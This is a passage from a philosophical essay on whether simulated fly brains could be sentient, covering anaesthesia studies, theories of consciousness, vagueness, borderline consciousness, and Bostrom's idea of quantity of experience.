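A fly breathing 0.4% halothane might therefore be active or motionless, depending on its previous state. Friedman and colleagues compare this to agar, a jelly that melts at 85°C but doesn't set again until it cools to 40°C.

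The group measured halothane in mouse brains and in whole flies, and found less of it when the animals emerged from anaesthesia than when they entered it. Gas lingering in the body after its concentration in the air had dropped therefore can't fully explain the gap. In flies with a mutation in a potassium channel called *Shaker*, which makes them sleep less, the gap almost disappeared, and the two isoflurane figures were 0.49% and 0.47%.

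Sebastián and Martínez's equation would predict this pattern, with different switching points in the two directions. But the group scored each fly only as moving or not moving, so the measure could not detect partial consciousness. *Take Off, Landing, and Fly Anesthesia* (Sanders and Maze, 2013) lists unconsciousness, unresponsiveness and absence of pain as separate components of anaesthesia. A motionless fly is unresponsive, but it can have lost experience only if it had any before the anaesthetic.

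The effect is less clear in people. *Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* reports that human studies have found it inconsistently, and that it weakens over time in individual mice. *The Inert Brain* proposes that it is a form of the grogginess that follows sleep. If so, it would still be a real feature of brains, but perhaps not a barrier between consciousness and unconsciousness.

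### Ignition

Global neuronal workspace theory gives the best-known reason to expect experience to switch on or off in the human brain. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, planning and memory. The broadcast begins with "ignition", a sudden amplification of activity across distant regions, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

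Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested this prediction in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants, including 34 patients with electrodes inside their skulls, looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

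Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, since the person's experience changes both times. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes analyzed, many responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A further exploratory analysis found one electrode that came close, but its bursts were earlier than predicted. The method could detect the pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. The lasting synchrony that integrated information theory predicted at the back of the brain didn't appear either.

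The result weakens the claim that every change in experience comes with a prefrontal ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. The study provides little evidence about whether seeing has a threshold, because every image was easy to see. Researchers testing for one would have to compare images that people only sometimes notice. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

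### Changing state and losing machinery

Even perfect evidence that experience switches on abruptly in living brains would not settle whether it does so as a simulation gains detail. The people in these experiments could already have experiences, and the researchers varied what they saw. An anaesthetised mouse still has the same brain it had when awake. Coarse-graining, however, removes parts of the mechanism itself. Experiments on living brains could therefore show that experience starts and stops abruptly in those brains, but not how simple a system can be and still have experiences.

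The evolution of experience is a closer comparison, because it also concerns which kinds of system can have experience at all. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) discusses the view that experience is what perception, memory and the control of behaviour feel like from the inside. On that view, experience emerged gradually as these abilities evolved. Even if that took millions of years, experience could still switch on or off abruptly in an individual animal, such as a mouse that loses it within seconds.

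A simulation might also lose the switch. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel accepts for the sake of argument that workspace theory is true and that human ignition is nearly always complete, but he sees no reason why an artificial system would have to work the same way. Its designers could make information available to only some of its processes, or connect its parts so loosely that it is unclear whether they share a workspace. Such a system could have "half-ignitions", in which it is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not.

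Schwitzgebel compares the human workspace to a basketball hoop, which is built so that people can nearly always tell whether the ball went through. A simulated animal's workspace need not have such a clear threshold. If a programmer merges the neurons that produce a sharp ignition in the real animal, the coarser model might broadcast information weakly or to only a few of its parts. He also suspects that human experience is less clear-cut than it seems, because introspection and memory may add sharp boundaries afterwards. If so, some of the all-or-none ratings in the visibility experiments may reflect how people remember and report what they saw.

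## Can it be indeterminate whether a simulated organism is sentient?

Half-ignitions would be borderline cases of consciousness. Some philosophers think such cases must exist, while others think the idea makes no sense. Simon notes in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017) that whether beings such as fish and fetuses could have borderline moral status probably depends on which side is right.

### A million small simplifications

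Suppose a programmer starts with model A, the molecular fly, and makes one tiny simplification at a time. Early steps each merge two molecules into one bead. Later ones remove a single ion channel, shrink one neuron to a point, or replace one connection with a line of code that does roughly the same job. In a brain the size of Shiu and colleagues' model, shrinking the neurons one by one would take 127,400 steps. Eventually only the few rules of model E are left. For simplicity, say that the series has a million steps, and number the models from 0 to 1,000,000. (Simplifying in a different order would give a different series.)

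A short argument seems to show that the last model is sentient:

1. Model 0 is sentient.
2. If any model in the series is sentient, so is the next, because one tiny simplification can't make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing.
3. Therefore model 1,000,000 is sentient.

This argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, which concludes that a single grain of sand is a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If the last model isn't sentient, and one tiny addition can't create sentience, then model 0 isn't sentient either.

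People who think that model 0 is sentient and model 1,000,000 isn't must reject the claim that a single step never makes the difference between being sentient and not. But if that claim is false, there seems to be a sentient model followed by one that isn't, as the threshold view says. Whether this argument is enough to establish the threshold view depends on what vagueness is.

### Three accounts of vagueness

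Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, one model is the last sentient one, perhaps number 612,407. The boundary depends on how people use the word "sentient", in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. Slightly different usage would have moved it, so even someone who named the right model would be guessing.

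For most vague words, nothing remarkable happens at a boundary of this kind, unlike when a strut buckles. If men are lined up by how much hair they have, the last man who counts as bald looks just like the next man, who doesn't.

Supervaluationists say that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, which are ways of making it exact that respect all the clear cases. Suppose every acceptable sharpening of "sentient" puts the last sentient model between 400,000 and 900,000. Then "model 300,000 is sentient" is true, because it is true on every sharpening. "Model 600,000 is sentient" is neither true nor false, because it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. "There is a last sentient model" is true, because every sharpening has one, although it is not the same model on all of them.

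Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. In a simple version, "this model is sentient" is fully true up to model 400,000, and its degree of truth then falls steadily to zero at model 900,000, passing 0.6 at model 600,000. Each step lowers the degree by only two millionths. This explains why it is so tempting to say that one step never matters, even though half a million steps take the claim from fully true to fully false.

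The table compares the three accounts. The last column follows a common rule that gives an "or" statement the higher of its two parts' degrees and an "and" statement the lower.

| Claim | Unknowable cut-off | Acceptable sharpenings | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 600,000 is sentient | true or false, but nobody can know which | neither true nor false | 0.6 |
| Model 600,000 either is or isn't sentient | true | true | 0.6 |
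| Some model is sentient and the next isn't | true | true, but not of any particular pair | 0.5 |

A degree of truth of 0.6 is different from a 60% chance of pain, pain at 60% strength, or Bostrom's idea of a smaller quantity of experience. On the second and third accounts, someone who knew everything about model 600,000 would have nothing left to discover about whether it was sentient.

These accounts explain how a vague word works, but they don't show that "sentient" or "conscious" is vague. Consciousness might instead have no borderline cases, just as a hydrogen atom's electron is either in its lowest energy state or not (ignoring quantum superposition).

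### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that consciousness is vague, because it is the least bad of four options:

- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious.
- There is a sharp boundary between conscious systems and the rest.
- Some systems are borderline cases.

Most people find it incredible that everything is conscious or that nothing is, and Schwitzgebel argues that these views may not avoid the problem. Someone who thinks that every electron is conscious still has to say which groups of electrons are conscious as a whole. Unless every scattered collection of particles counts, this boundary is also either sharp or vague. Philosophers who deny that anything is conscious usually mean that the traditional concept is confused. They would still want a word for what a person feeling a pinch has and a stone lacks, and they would have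 to say whether that word has a sharp or vague boundary.

His case against a sharp boundary begins with current theories, nearly all of which base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. A brain can broadcast information to more or fewer of its parts, and an animal can learn more or less flexibly. These theories amount to the claim that a system is conscious if it has enough of the relevant feature, and none gives a reason to draw the line at an exact amount. If a theorist picked a number anyway, either something important would change there, which the evidence doesn't suggest, or nothing would, and there would be no reason to care about that number more than its neighbours.

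A sudden transition can still include borderline cases. Water cools by degrees and then suddenly freezes, but it passes through intermediate states, however briefly. Schwitzgebel accepts that brains also have abrupt transitions, such as waking up, but he only needs some borderline cases somewhere. A bifurcation like the one in Sebastián and Martínez's equation would make such cases brief or rare, but wouldn't show that they are impossible.

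Many properties of water change together when it freezes, but the changes in people who fall asleep or go under anaesthesia are less coordinated. People report dreams from several stages of sleep, and some patients are apparently conscious under general anaesthesia. If consciousness always switched sharply while memory, attention and behaviour changed gradually, consciousness would have surprisingly little effect on them. The usual evidence for consciousness also could not show where the switch was.

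The switch from no experience to some might be hard to detect because it is tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view, comparing the switch to the difference between owning nothing and owning a single penny. But it is hard to find a creature with so little conscious experience. A lizard can see complex scenes, so if it sees consciously, it presumably sees more than one grey dot.

The same difficulty arises for simulated flies. Shiu and colleagues' point-neuron model of the fly brain produces distinct signals for feeding and grooming. If it is conscious, it would be odd if it had only the simplest possible experience. Looking for a model simple enough to have only that experience would lead towards the crudest programs, and eventually to thermostats.

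Schwitzgebel's argument is strong for people who think that consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes. He concedes that someone who is sure borderline cases are impossible could reject that assumption instead. The argument also doesn't establish which cases are borderline. He suggests snails, fetuses and barely visible images as candidates, without committing to any of them.

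### Is a dim light a borderline case?

The main objection is that borderline consciousness seems impossible to imagine. Many philosophers compare consciousness to a light, which is on even when it is very dim. Simon accepts that experiences can be more or less intense, but he thinks even the faintest is definitely an experience. Someone who tries to picture a snail halfway between having experiences and having none will end up picturing either a faint experience or no experience at all.

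Schwitzgebel agrees that dim consciousness is still consciousness, and that a person who wakes up groggy and confused is clearly conscious. He also feels the pull of the objection, but he thinks it is illegitimate to demand that we imagine a borderline state from the inside. That would require imagining what it is like to be in the state, and there is nothing that a borderline state is definitely like. He compares this to demanding that a shade on the edge of green match a sample of definite green before anyone accepts that the shade is borderline.

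This seems right, but it only removes an objection without explaining what borderline consciousness is. Schwitzgebel admits that readers will have to accept some dissatisfaction, though he thinks the right theory of consciousness would help. If scientists knew, for example, that a workspace of one size was enough for consciousness and that a somewhat smaller one wasn't, they could study the sizes in between. Simulations would suit this research better than animals, because a programmer could build every model in the range and describe each one exactly.

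### Must consciousness be sharp?

Michael Antony argues in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) that both concepts are sharp. He sets out four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything, and claims that "conscious state" fails some of them.

As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, someone who understands a vague concept can picture a series in which some ingredient gradually changes, such as the amount of hair between a full head and a bald one. Consciousness seems to have no such ingredient. Having a point of view can't be the ingredient, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Physical or functional structure can't be either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about whether structure is what matters. Antony could therefore deny that the series of fly models helps anyone conceive of borderline consciousness,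 however small its steps.

Schwitzgebel replies that people may not fully understand the concept of consciousness yet. In 1500, people could talk about gold and living things without knowing what made something gold or alive. They might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that life has a sharp boundary, which is nearly the reverse of the truth. Antony suggests that the concept of consciousness might become graded as science advances, so the two may not disagree much.

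Simon thinks Antony's argument faces serious objections and offers a different one. He begins with the principle that every borderline case has a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline, without just saying that it is. "Five feet ten inches tall" does this for "tall", at least among European men. He then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically and functionally just like people but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, no physical or functional description can show that something is a borderline case of consciousness, because a speaker could always conceive of the same system without experience.

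Simon explicitly applies this to a series of systems whose functional complexity gradually decreases, and the fly models are such a series. Describing the experience itself doesn't give us a borderline case either. A sound might get so quiet that the listener can't tell whether it is there, but the experience of it might still stop at an exact point. Simon also rules out the other descriptions that philosophers have proposed, and concludes that consciousness has no borderline cases.

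Simon's starting principle is plausible for "tall", because how people use the word settles who counts as tall, but less plausible for a word that refers to something in nature that nobody yet understands. Schwitzgebel objects that Simon, like Antony, moves too quickly from people's inability to describe borderline cases to the conclusion that none exist. Simon allows one exception. If matter has an inner nature that physics doesn't describe, people might one day develop concepts for it that let them recognise borderline consciousness.

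In "Is Consciousness Vague?" (2023), Geoffrey Hall uses the logic of vagueness to answer Antony and Simon. He argues that vagueness about whether a state is conscious can spread to claims about what people know, and so prevent them from definitely knowing of any borderline case. The lack of a clear example would then be what we should expect if consciousness were vague.

*Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes a related point, drawing on Thomas Nagel. People imagine an experience from the inside by putting themselves into a state that resembles it. If they tried this with a borderline experience, the resulting state would itself be only borderline conscious, so it would be unclear whether they had succeeded.

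Michael Tye used to think that consciousness was vague, but in a 2021 book he argued for a compromise. He thinks that any physical basis for consciousness must be vague, but that borderline consciousness is inconceivable. To reconcile these claims, he proposes that the basic particles of matter all have a simple, sharp feature called consciousness*. A larger system has it too when its parts form representations that are ready to guide action and deliberation. A rock isn't conscious as a whole because its conscious* particles don't form such representations.

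The reviewer objects that this only moves the problem. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a system's parts are arranged in the right way, so any sharp boundary for the whole system would still be arbitrary. If Tye is right, the computer running the fly models has conscious* particles throughout the series, and the models differ in whether their internal states represent things and guide action in the required way. It is hard to see how one small simplification could determine whether they do.

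The reviewer also suggests that the belief in a sharp boundary for consciousness may be left over from dualism. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that life couldn't have borderline cases, because a thing either had the vital force or didn't. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force, and viruses now seem a reasonable example of borderline life. Tye replies that a similar change in the concept of consciousness would mean that experience had never existed, which he considers absurd. But people who gave up the vital force didn't conclude that nothing had ever been alive, and the reviewer sees no reason why consciousness should be different.

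None of these arguments for sharpness seems to outweigh Schwitzgebel's, unless one already doubts that consciousness depends on physical or functional processes. But they do show that borderline consciousness is much harder to understand than borderline baldness.

### Whale oil and tickles

Sentience could be vague even if consciousness is sharp. Simon allows that "pain" is vague, because an experience might fall somewhere between a pain and a tickle. Similarly, a simulated fly might definitely have an experience that is a borderline case of feeling bad. If none of its other experiences felt clearly good or bad, the fly would be only borderline sentient. The dim-light objection doesn't apply to this case, because the fly would still be definitely conscious.

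"Conscious" may also have more than one possible meaning. David Papineau compares it to a word for whale oil in a community that later starts using a petroleum product with the same look and uses. The old word covers the new product if it always meant anything with that look and those uses, but not if it meant a particular substance. Quite possibly, the way people used the word doesn't settle which it meant. Papineau thinks it is similarly unsettled whether "conscious" refers to a type of brain state or to the functional role that this state plays.

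If he is right, the problem starts with model 0. Even if the molecular fly reproduced everything a fly's brain does, it could still be indeterminate whether "conscious" applies to it, because it would have the functional role without the biology. Adding more detail wouldn't settle the question. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness is indeterminate in this way. He thinks "conscious" refers to one obvious property that all experiences share, even if nobody knows its physical basis.

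### Mogensen's reply to Chalmers

Mogensen uses vagueness to answer the fading-qualia argument. He describes a third possibility for Joe, the man at the basketball game, besides his experience fading or suddenly disappearing.

At the start, the man definitely has his vivid experience of the game. After many replacements, it is indeterminate whether he still has it, but he definitely has no other, so he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. After still more replacements, he definitely has no experience at all. In no neighbouring pair of cases is the experience definitely present in one and definitely gone in the next. Nor does anyone in the series definitely have a dull experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

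The man keeps saying that he is conscious even when this is neither true nor false. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry anyone. Robot, the silicon copy at the end of the series, says the same thing with no experience at all, which Chalmers's opponents accept from the outset. Chalmers's premise is that conscious beings are good judges of their own experience, and nobody in the series is a definite counterexample to it.

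On the biological theory Mogensen has in mind, each experience is a particular large-scale pattern of activity in living brain tissue. The chips change only what the pattern is made of, so the experience would stay vivid until it was gone. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else.

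This explanation depends on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Suppose the surgeons begin by replacing every neuron that handles vision and no others. Mogensen denies that the man would then lose his sight while still hearing the crowd, and so be badly wrong when he said that he could see. The neurons for hearing produce an experience only as part of the overall pattern, which still includes visual information, now carried by chips. The man therefore has the whole experience, including sight, if that pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if it doesn't.

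Holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts a version of it. Victor Lamme proposes a well-known alternative, in which activity in the visual areas can produce visual experience by itself. But people might not be able to report activity confined to those areas, so Lamme's theory also casts doubt on Chalmers's claim that people judge their own experience reliably. Mogensen therefore thinks that Chalmers's argument faces a problem whether we accept holism or Lamme's theory, although he allows that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism.

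All this assumes that vague statements can fail to be true or false. If Williamson is right that they can't, replacing one particular neuron does end a vivid experience, and Mogensen's example of an ever-fainter sentence about yellow socks is meant to make that seem less absurd. The example also suggests why Joe wouldn't notice anything wrong. When people attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky. If Joe's brain still represented the uniforms as bright, and only the state representing them had degraded, he would have no duller colors to notice.

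### Does the reply work for coarse-graining?

Mogensen's reply doesn't apply easily to the fly models. On the biological theory he describes, none of them is conscious, because all of them, starting with Model 0, lack living tissue, as Robot does.

Someone who thinks that experience depends on the pattern, whatever it is made of, can suppose that model 0 is conscious. But coarse-graining changes the pattern. For example, the Kenyon cells in Minnick and colleagues' network were far too active. Mogensen can say that the man at the game has no other experience because the pattern stays the same throughout. In a series of models whose internal behavior changes more and more, a new pattern might be a new experience, which could be fainter or poorer than the original.

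Mogensen's own discussion of blindness supports this. He doesn't think people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex lose all experience. Their brains still have an overall pattern of activity, but it lacks visual information, so they have experience without sight. Deleting the visual neurons from a simulated fly is much more like this damage than like replacing them with perfect chips.

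Coarse-graining would also undermine his two analogies. It would be like grinding away the statue's nose and beard, rather than replacing its bronze with gold. The statue would become cruder, and perhaps stop depicting anyone in particular, long before it became unclear whether there was a statue at all. Similarly, a coarser model may be more like a sentence with missing words than a fainter one. If "Teru is wearing yellow socks" becomes "Teru is wearing socks", it is still legible but leaves out the color.

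Some simplifications may be exceptions, because they might make the underlying activity cruder without changing anything that a fly's brain represents. The comparison with faint writing would still be a good one for those. Identifying them would require a theory of what the fly's brain represents.

Defenders of borderline cases don't need Mogensen's claim that no fainter experience occurs. He needs it to avoid the puzzle about Joe, but that puzzle doesn't arise when functioning declines along with experience. Schwitzgebel's argument still gives a reason to expect borderline cases, because the features that current theories count as the basis of consciousness would mostly weaken by degrees as the models got simpler. A fly's experience might become poorer over thousands of steps, then reach a range in which it was indeterminate whether any remained, and finally be definitely absent. The argument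 doesn't establish how long that range would be. It could include half of the million models or only a few dozen.

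## In what ways could a coarser simulation have less experience?

A coarser simulation of a fly could have less experience than a finer one in at least five ways. Suppose the simulated fly walks onto a hot surface, and in the more detailed models this hurts. In the coarser model, the pain might be weaker, or it might seem shorter. The fly might feel no difference between a warm surface and a scorching one. Its feeling of heat might not belong to the same experience as the smell of food nearby. Or there might be a smaller quantity of exactly the same pain.

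### Fewer distinctions and weaker feelings

Coarse-graining is most likely to reduce a fly's experience by removing some distinctions, because merging parts of a model usually merges some of the states it can be in. For example, a point-neuron model could blur smells together if its Kenyon cells were overactive, as they are in Minnick and colleagues' network. If each smell activated a random 7% of these cells, about as many as in a living fly, any two smells would share only about 7% of their active cells. At the network's 68%, they would share about 68%. If smells feel different because different cells respond to them, they would feel much more alike to the simulated fly. Model E's few rules allow even fewer distinctions, since they might treat all food as the same.

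It is harder to say which loss of detail would make a feeling weaker. Shiu and colleagues' model leaves out long-range chemical signals, which can strengthen the responses of many neurons at once in real brains, so their absence might weaken a feeling. But these signals can also dampen responses, so removing them might make pain worse. If stronger firing meant stronger feeling, the overactive Kenyon cells would give the simulated fly a more intense sense of smell than a real fly has.

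A programmer can also change how strongly a model responds without changing its detail. For example, raising the strength per synapse in Shiu and colleagues' model would make its neurons respond more strongly. Model E might store pain as a number, which a programmer could multiply by a thousand. That presumably wouldn't make the pain worse unless it changed what the fly did, such as how much food it would give up to escape the heat.

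### Crude need not mean mild

A simulated fly with only a few distinct feelings could still feel them intensely, just as a smoke alarm with one volume can be louder than a radio with a hundred volume settings. A model that registers only "pain" or "no pain" can't feel many different pains, but we can't tell from this how bad its one pain is.

Evolution gives only weak reasons to expect the complexity and intensity of experience to go together. Suppose an animal has two levels of pain and would make better choices with three. It could evolve a new level between the old ones or above them both. Either change would help it choose, but only the second would make its worst pain worse. An animal that handles complicated trade-offs therefore probably has many levels of feeling, but none of them has to be extreme. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Mind and Value*, lists the relation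 between complexity and intensity as an open question.

Some arguments support a link. Needlessly severe pain might distract a simple animal from other dangers, and it might take more energy to produce. But an animal about to burn to death should ignore nearly everything else, and it isn't clear why a worse feeling would need more energy.

These arguments help even less with a simulation, because when a programmer merges ten levels of pain into one, natural selection doesn't shape the result. That one level might feel like the mildest of the ten or the worst. Someone could also hold that a pain is intense only in comparison with the other pains the same animal can feel. On that view, the pain of a fly with only one level of pain would have no definite intensity, which is different from being mild. Estimates of how much simple animals can suffer face the same difficulty.

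### How long does a simulated pain last?

A computer might need an hour to simulate one second of a fly's life. The simulated fly couldn't notice the delay, because each of its states would follow from the one before, just as at full speed. If it felt pain, how long the pain seemed to last would have to depend on what happened inside the simulation. The Global Priorities Institute agenda includes the question of whether the duration of a pleasant or unpleasant experience should be understood as clock time or as felt time.

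A coarser simulation could shorten felt time by using longer time steps. The voltages in a point-neuron network change over milliseconds, but an ecosystem program might update its flies only once per simulated minute, so the fly's whole escape from the hot surface would be a single step. If felt duration depends on how many different states an animal passes through, that minute might feel like an instant to the fly.

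Losing detail could also have the opposite effect. If an experience lasts as long as the activity behind it, the Kenyon cells that wrongly kept firing could make the simulated fly keep experiencing a smell long after a real fly would have stopped. But researchers haven't settled what makes time seem long or short even to people, so these are only possibilities.

### One subject, two, or no definite number

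Coarse-graining could make a fly's experience less unified by leaving fewer connections between parts of its brain. In Eon Systems' virtual fly, for example, only a few neurons link the simulated brain to the walking controllers. If both the brain and the controllers had experiences, it would be hard to say whether those experiences were unified. A fly with less unified experience might have just as much experience in total, but it would no longer feel heat and smell food as parts of one experience.

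In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that something has together, so one body could contain several subjects. They argue that the number of subjects doesn't have to be a definite whole number, and that it may seem to be one only because of how vertebrates' brains usually work.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson apply workspace theory to an imagined system in which the processes that receive broadcast information form two clusters. Some information reaches both clusters, some reaches only one, and some reaches just a few processes in each. The system contains one subject if the clusters share enough information and two if they share none, but the theory gives no reason to expect an exact amount of sharing at which two subjects become one. They find similar problems in most other theories, and in real animals such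 as the octopus, whose arms work partly independently of its head.

The number of subjects can also be something other than a clear zero or one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say it might be intermediate, such as exactly 0.3589, or indeterminate, meaning neither definitely zero nor definitely one. They make an exception for integrated information theory, whose mathematics always gives a whole number. But they consider this a weakness of the theory, because a tiny change in structure can then make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of subjects.

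Their argument is about as strong as Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline consciousness, since both rely on the physical basis of experience changing gradually. Their argument makes it hard to believe that the number of subjects is always a definite whole number. But it seems enough to say that the number is indeterminate in the unclear cases. A figure such as 0.3589 makes sense only if there can be a fraction of a subject or of an experience, which needs a separate argument.

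### Two identical brains

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) begins by asking whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state, identical down to their atoms, have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. The question is about the number of experiences, not the number of people, because one person might have two identical experiences at once.

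He gives three reasons to accept Duplication. One is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Cosmologists also think the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause pain, because every pain someone might cause would already exist.

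Another reason to count identical experiences separately is that doing so helps explain how measurements can be evidence in an infinite universe. Some observers in such a universe will measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin by mistake, even if its true temperature is 2.7. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence because far more observers get the right reading than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, this difference in numbers would disappear.

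Finally, Unification is odd in itself, because it implies that a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 pm, when it first entered a state that no other brain had been in, and stop two minutes later. Bostrom found only one opponent of Duplication, Arnold Zuboff, who argued that all conscious life contains just one person.

These are good reasons to reject Unification, although the first mainly shows that the view would be uncomfortable to live by. From here on, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. In his example of the split wires, the second experience begins when the insulator goes in. Before that, current blocked in one half of a wire could flow through the other half. Afterwards, the two halves would respond separately if they received different signals. The number of experiences therefore depends partly on what a system would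 do in circumstances that may never arise.

### An unreliable computer that gets lucky

Bostrom imagines a computer with unreliable parts. One such part is an AND-gate, which should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, but which gives the right output with a probability of only 99%. A computer made of such parts would usually go wrong. On a rare run, though, every part might happen to do what a perfect part would have done. The table shows how likely this is for only a hundred gate operations.

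| Chance that a gate follows its rule | Chance of 100 correct outputs in a row |
|---|---|
| 100% | certain |
| 99% | about 37% |
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 75% | about 1 in 3 trillion |
| 50% | about 1 in a million trillion trillion |

A program complex enough to have experiences would need vastly more operations, and so vastly more luck, but the argument only requires that such a run is possible.

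Every lucky run goes through the same sequence of states. In the top row, the computer is running the program and so has the experience. In the bottom row, each output is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the inputs. Bostrom thinks nothing is running the program in that case, even though the outputs happen to match those of a computer that is running it.

The experience must therefore disappear somewhere between the two. It would be strange if gates that followed their rule 83.2% of the time produced the whole experience and gates at 83.1% produced none. The experience also can't disappear piece by piece, with sight going before hearing, because all the gates become less reliable together. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same. A computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, though he gives no formula for calculating this figure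 from the gates' reliability.

A pain whose quantity drops from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same to whoever has it. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one subject has it instead of two.

One could resist the argument by saying that experience depends only on what actually happens in a system, not on what would have happened otherwise. Every lucky run would then have the full experience, including the run of coin tosses. That seems hard to believe, but perhaps no harder than believing in 0.85 of a pain. One could also say that in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether the computer is running the program at all. Bostrom considers this and replies that fractions could then make the ordinary concept of a mind more precise. His reply is reasonable, but it makes 0.85 a useful convention instead of a fact he has discovered.

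### Does this explain what happens to Joe?

Bostrom uses fractional quantities of experience to answer the fading-qualia argument. Joe, whose brain is half silicon, might see the basketball uniforms as brightly as ever but have only half as much of the experience. He would be right that the colours were bright, and would not be failing to notice any fading.

Mogensen objects that Bostrom also has to say what happens at the end of the series. If the quality of the experience never changes, then Robot, who is all silicon, is conscious too, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. If it stays the same only until the last step, a vivid experience suddenly disappears, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's case against that.

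Bostrom could accept that Joe's experience ends when his last neuron is replaced. Chalmers found it absurd that a single neuron could make the difference between a whole field of experience and none. But if each of the billions of neurons in Joe's brain accounted for an equal share, the last replacement would remove less than a billionth of an experience. The quantity of experience would therefore shrink gradually, even though its quality ended abruptly.

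The bigger difficulty is that all of Joe's parts, including the chips, work reliably. Bostrom argued for fractional quantities of experience on the grounds that unreliable parts only partly run a program. So Bostrom's argument shows that experience could fade in quantity, but gives no reason to think that Joe's would. He only claims to have found a possibility that Chalmers overlooked, and he allows that other arguments might support Chalmers's principle.

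### A coarse model can be perfectly reliable

Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to most coarse-graining either. It concerns gates that sometimes break the rule they should follow, but a coarse model consistently follows a different rule. Shiu and colleagues' model makes some wrong predictions because it leaves things out, not because its parts misfire at random. If the rules it follows are enough for experience, the model has one whole experience, though perhaps a duller one than a fly's, and otherwise it has none.

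A simulation that uses random noise in place of missing detail probably doesn't have only a fraction of an experience for that reason. A programmer might replace thousands of ion channels with random numbers of the right average size, so that the model matched a particular fly only by luck. But real brains are noisy too, and a synapse often fails to pass on a signal. If noise left only a fraction of an experience, every living brain would have only a fraction. It is easier to believe that the noise is part of the program and that the brain runs it perfectly well, and the same reasoning applies to a noisy simulation.

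Merging neurons that do the same job wouldn't reduce the quantity of experience much, if at all. Bostrom considers a circuit in which every gate has a twin and the outputs of each pair join before they reach the next pair. He denies that the duplication doubles the experience, because a single gate is far too simple to have an experience by itself. By the same reasoning, replacing ten redundant neurons with one wouldn't cut the experience to a tenth.

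Quantity of experience, in Bostrom's sense, depends mostly on how many separate machines run a program. A crude simulation of a fly running on two computers would have twice as much experience as a detailed simulation running on one, if both have any experience. So a drop in quantity is a poor explanation of what a fly loses as its simulation gets simpler.

### Is there one scale of consciousness?

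Some philosophers think it makes no sense to add up a simulation's losses of distinctions and unity and call it, for example, 40% as conscious as a real fly. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains Blog, holds that every mental state either is conscious or isn't. On this view, being awake and seeing something clearly come in degrees, but having an experience doesn't. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that it does make sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others.

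Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, asks which properties would count as degrees of consciousness if they came in degrees. Not every difference in experience counts. A fly that can tell fifty smells apart has a richer experience than one that can tell five apart, but that alone may not make it more conscious. Lee applies his analysis to a range of theories and concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is true, but that on most of them it does. Integrated information theory is the clearest case, because it gives each system a number for how much consciousness it has.

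Even if Lee is right, different theories may not rank the fly models in the same order. A theory based on how widely information spreads could rank a small, well-connected model above a larger one with separate parts, while a theory based on how finely a system represents its surroundings could rank the larger one higher.

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen (2016) argue that the states of people who are asleep, anaesthetised or brain-damaged differ along several dimensions, such as what can enter a person's experience and what the person can use it for. For example, someone who is dreaming may see a vivid scene but be unable to act on anything around them. A patient with severe brain damage may have much simpler experiences but still follow a moving object with their eyes. Neither is simply more conscious than the other, so the authors reject the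 single scale from unconscious to fully awake that doctors and researchers often use.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, take a similar approach to differences between species. They propose five dimensions:

- how rich an animal's perception is
- how rich its feelings of good and bad are
- how unified its experience is at any one time
- how well its experience is connected over time
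- how far it is aware of itself.

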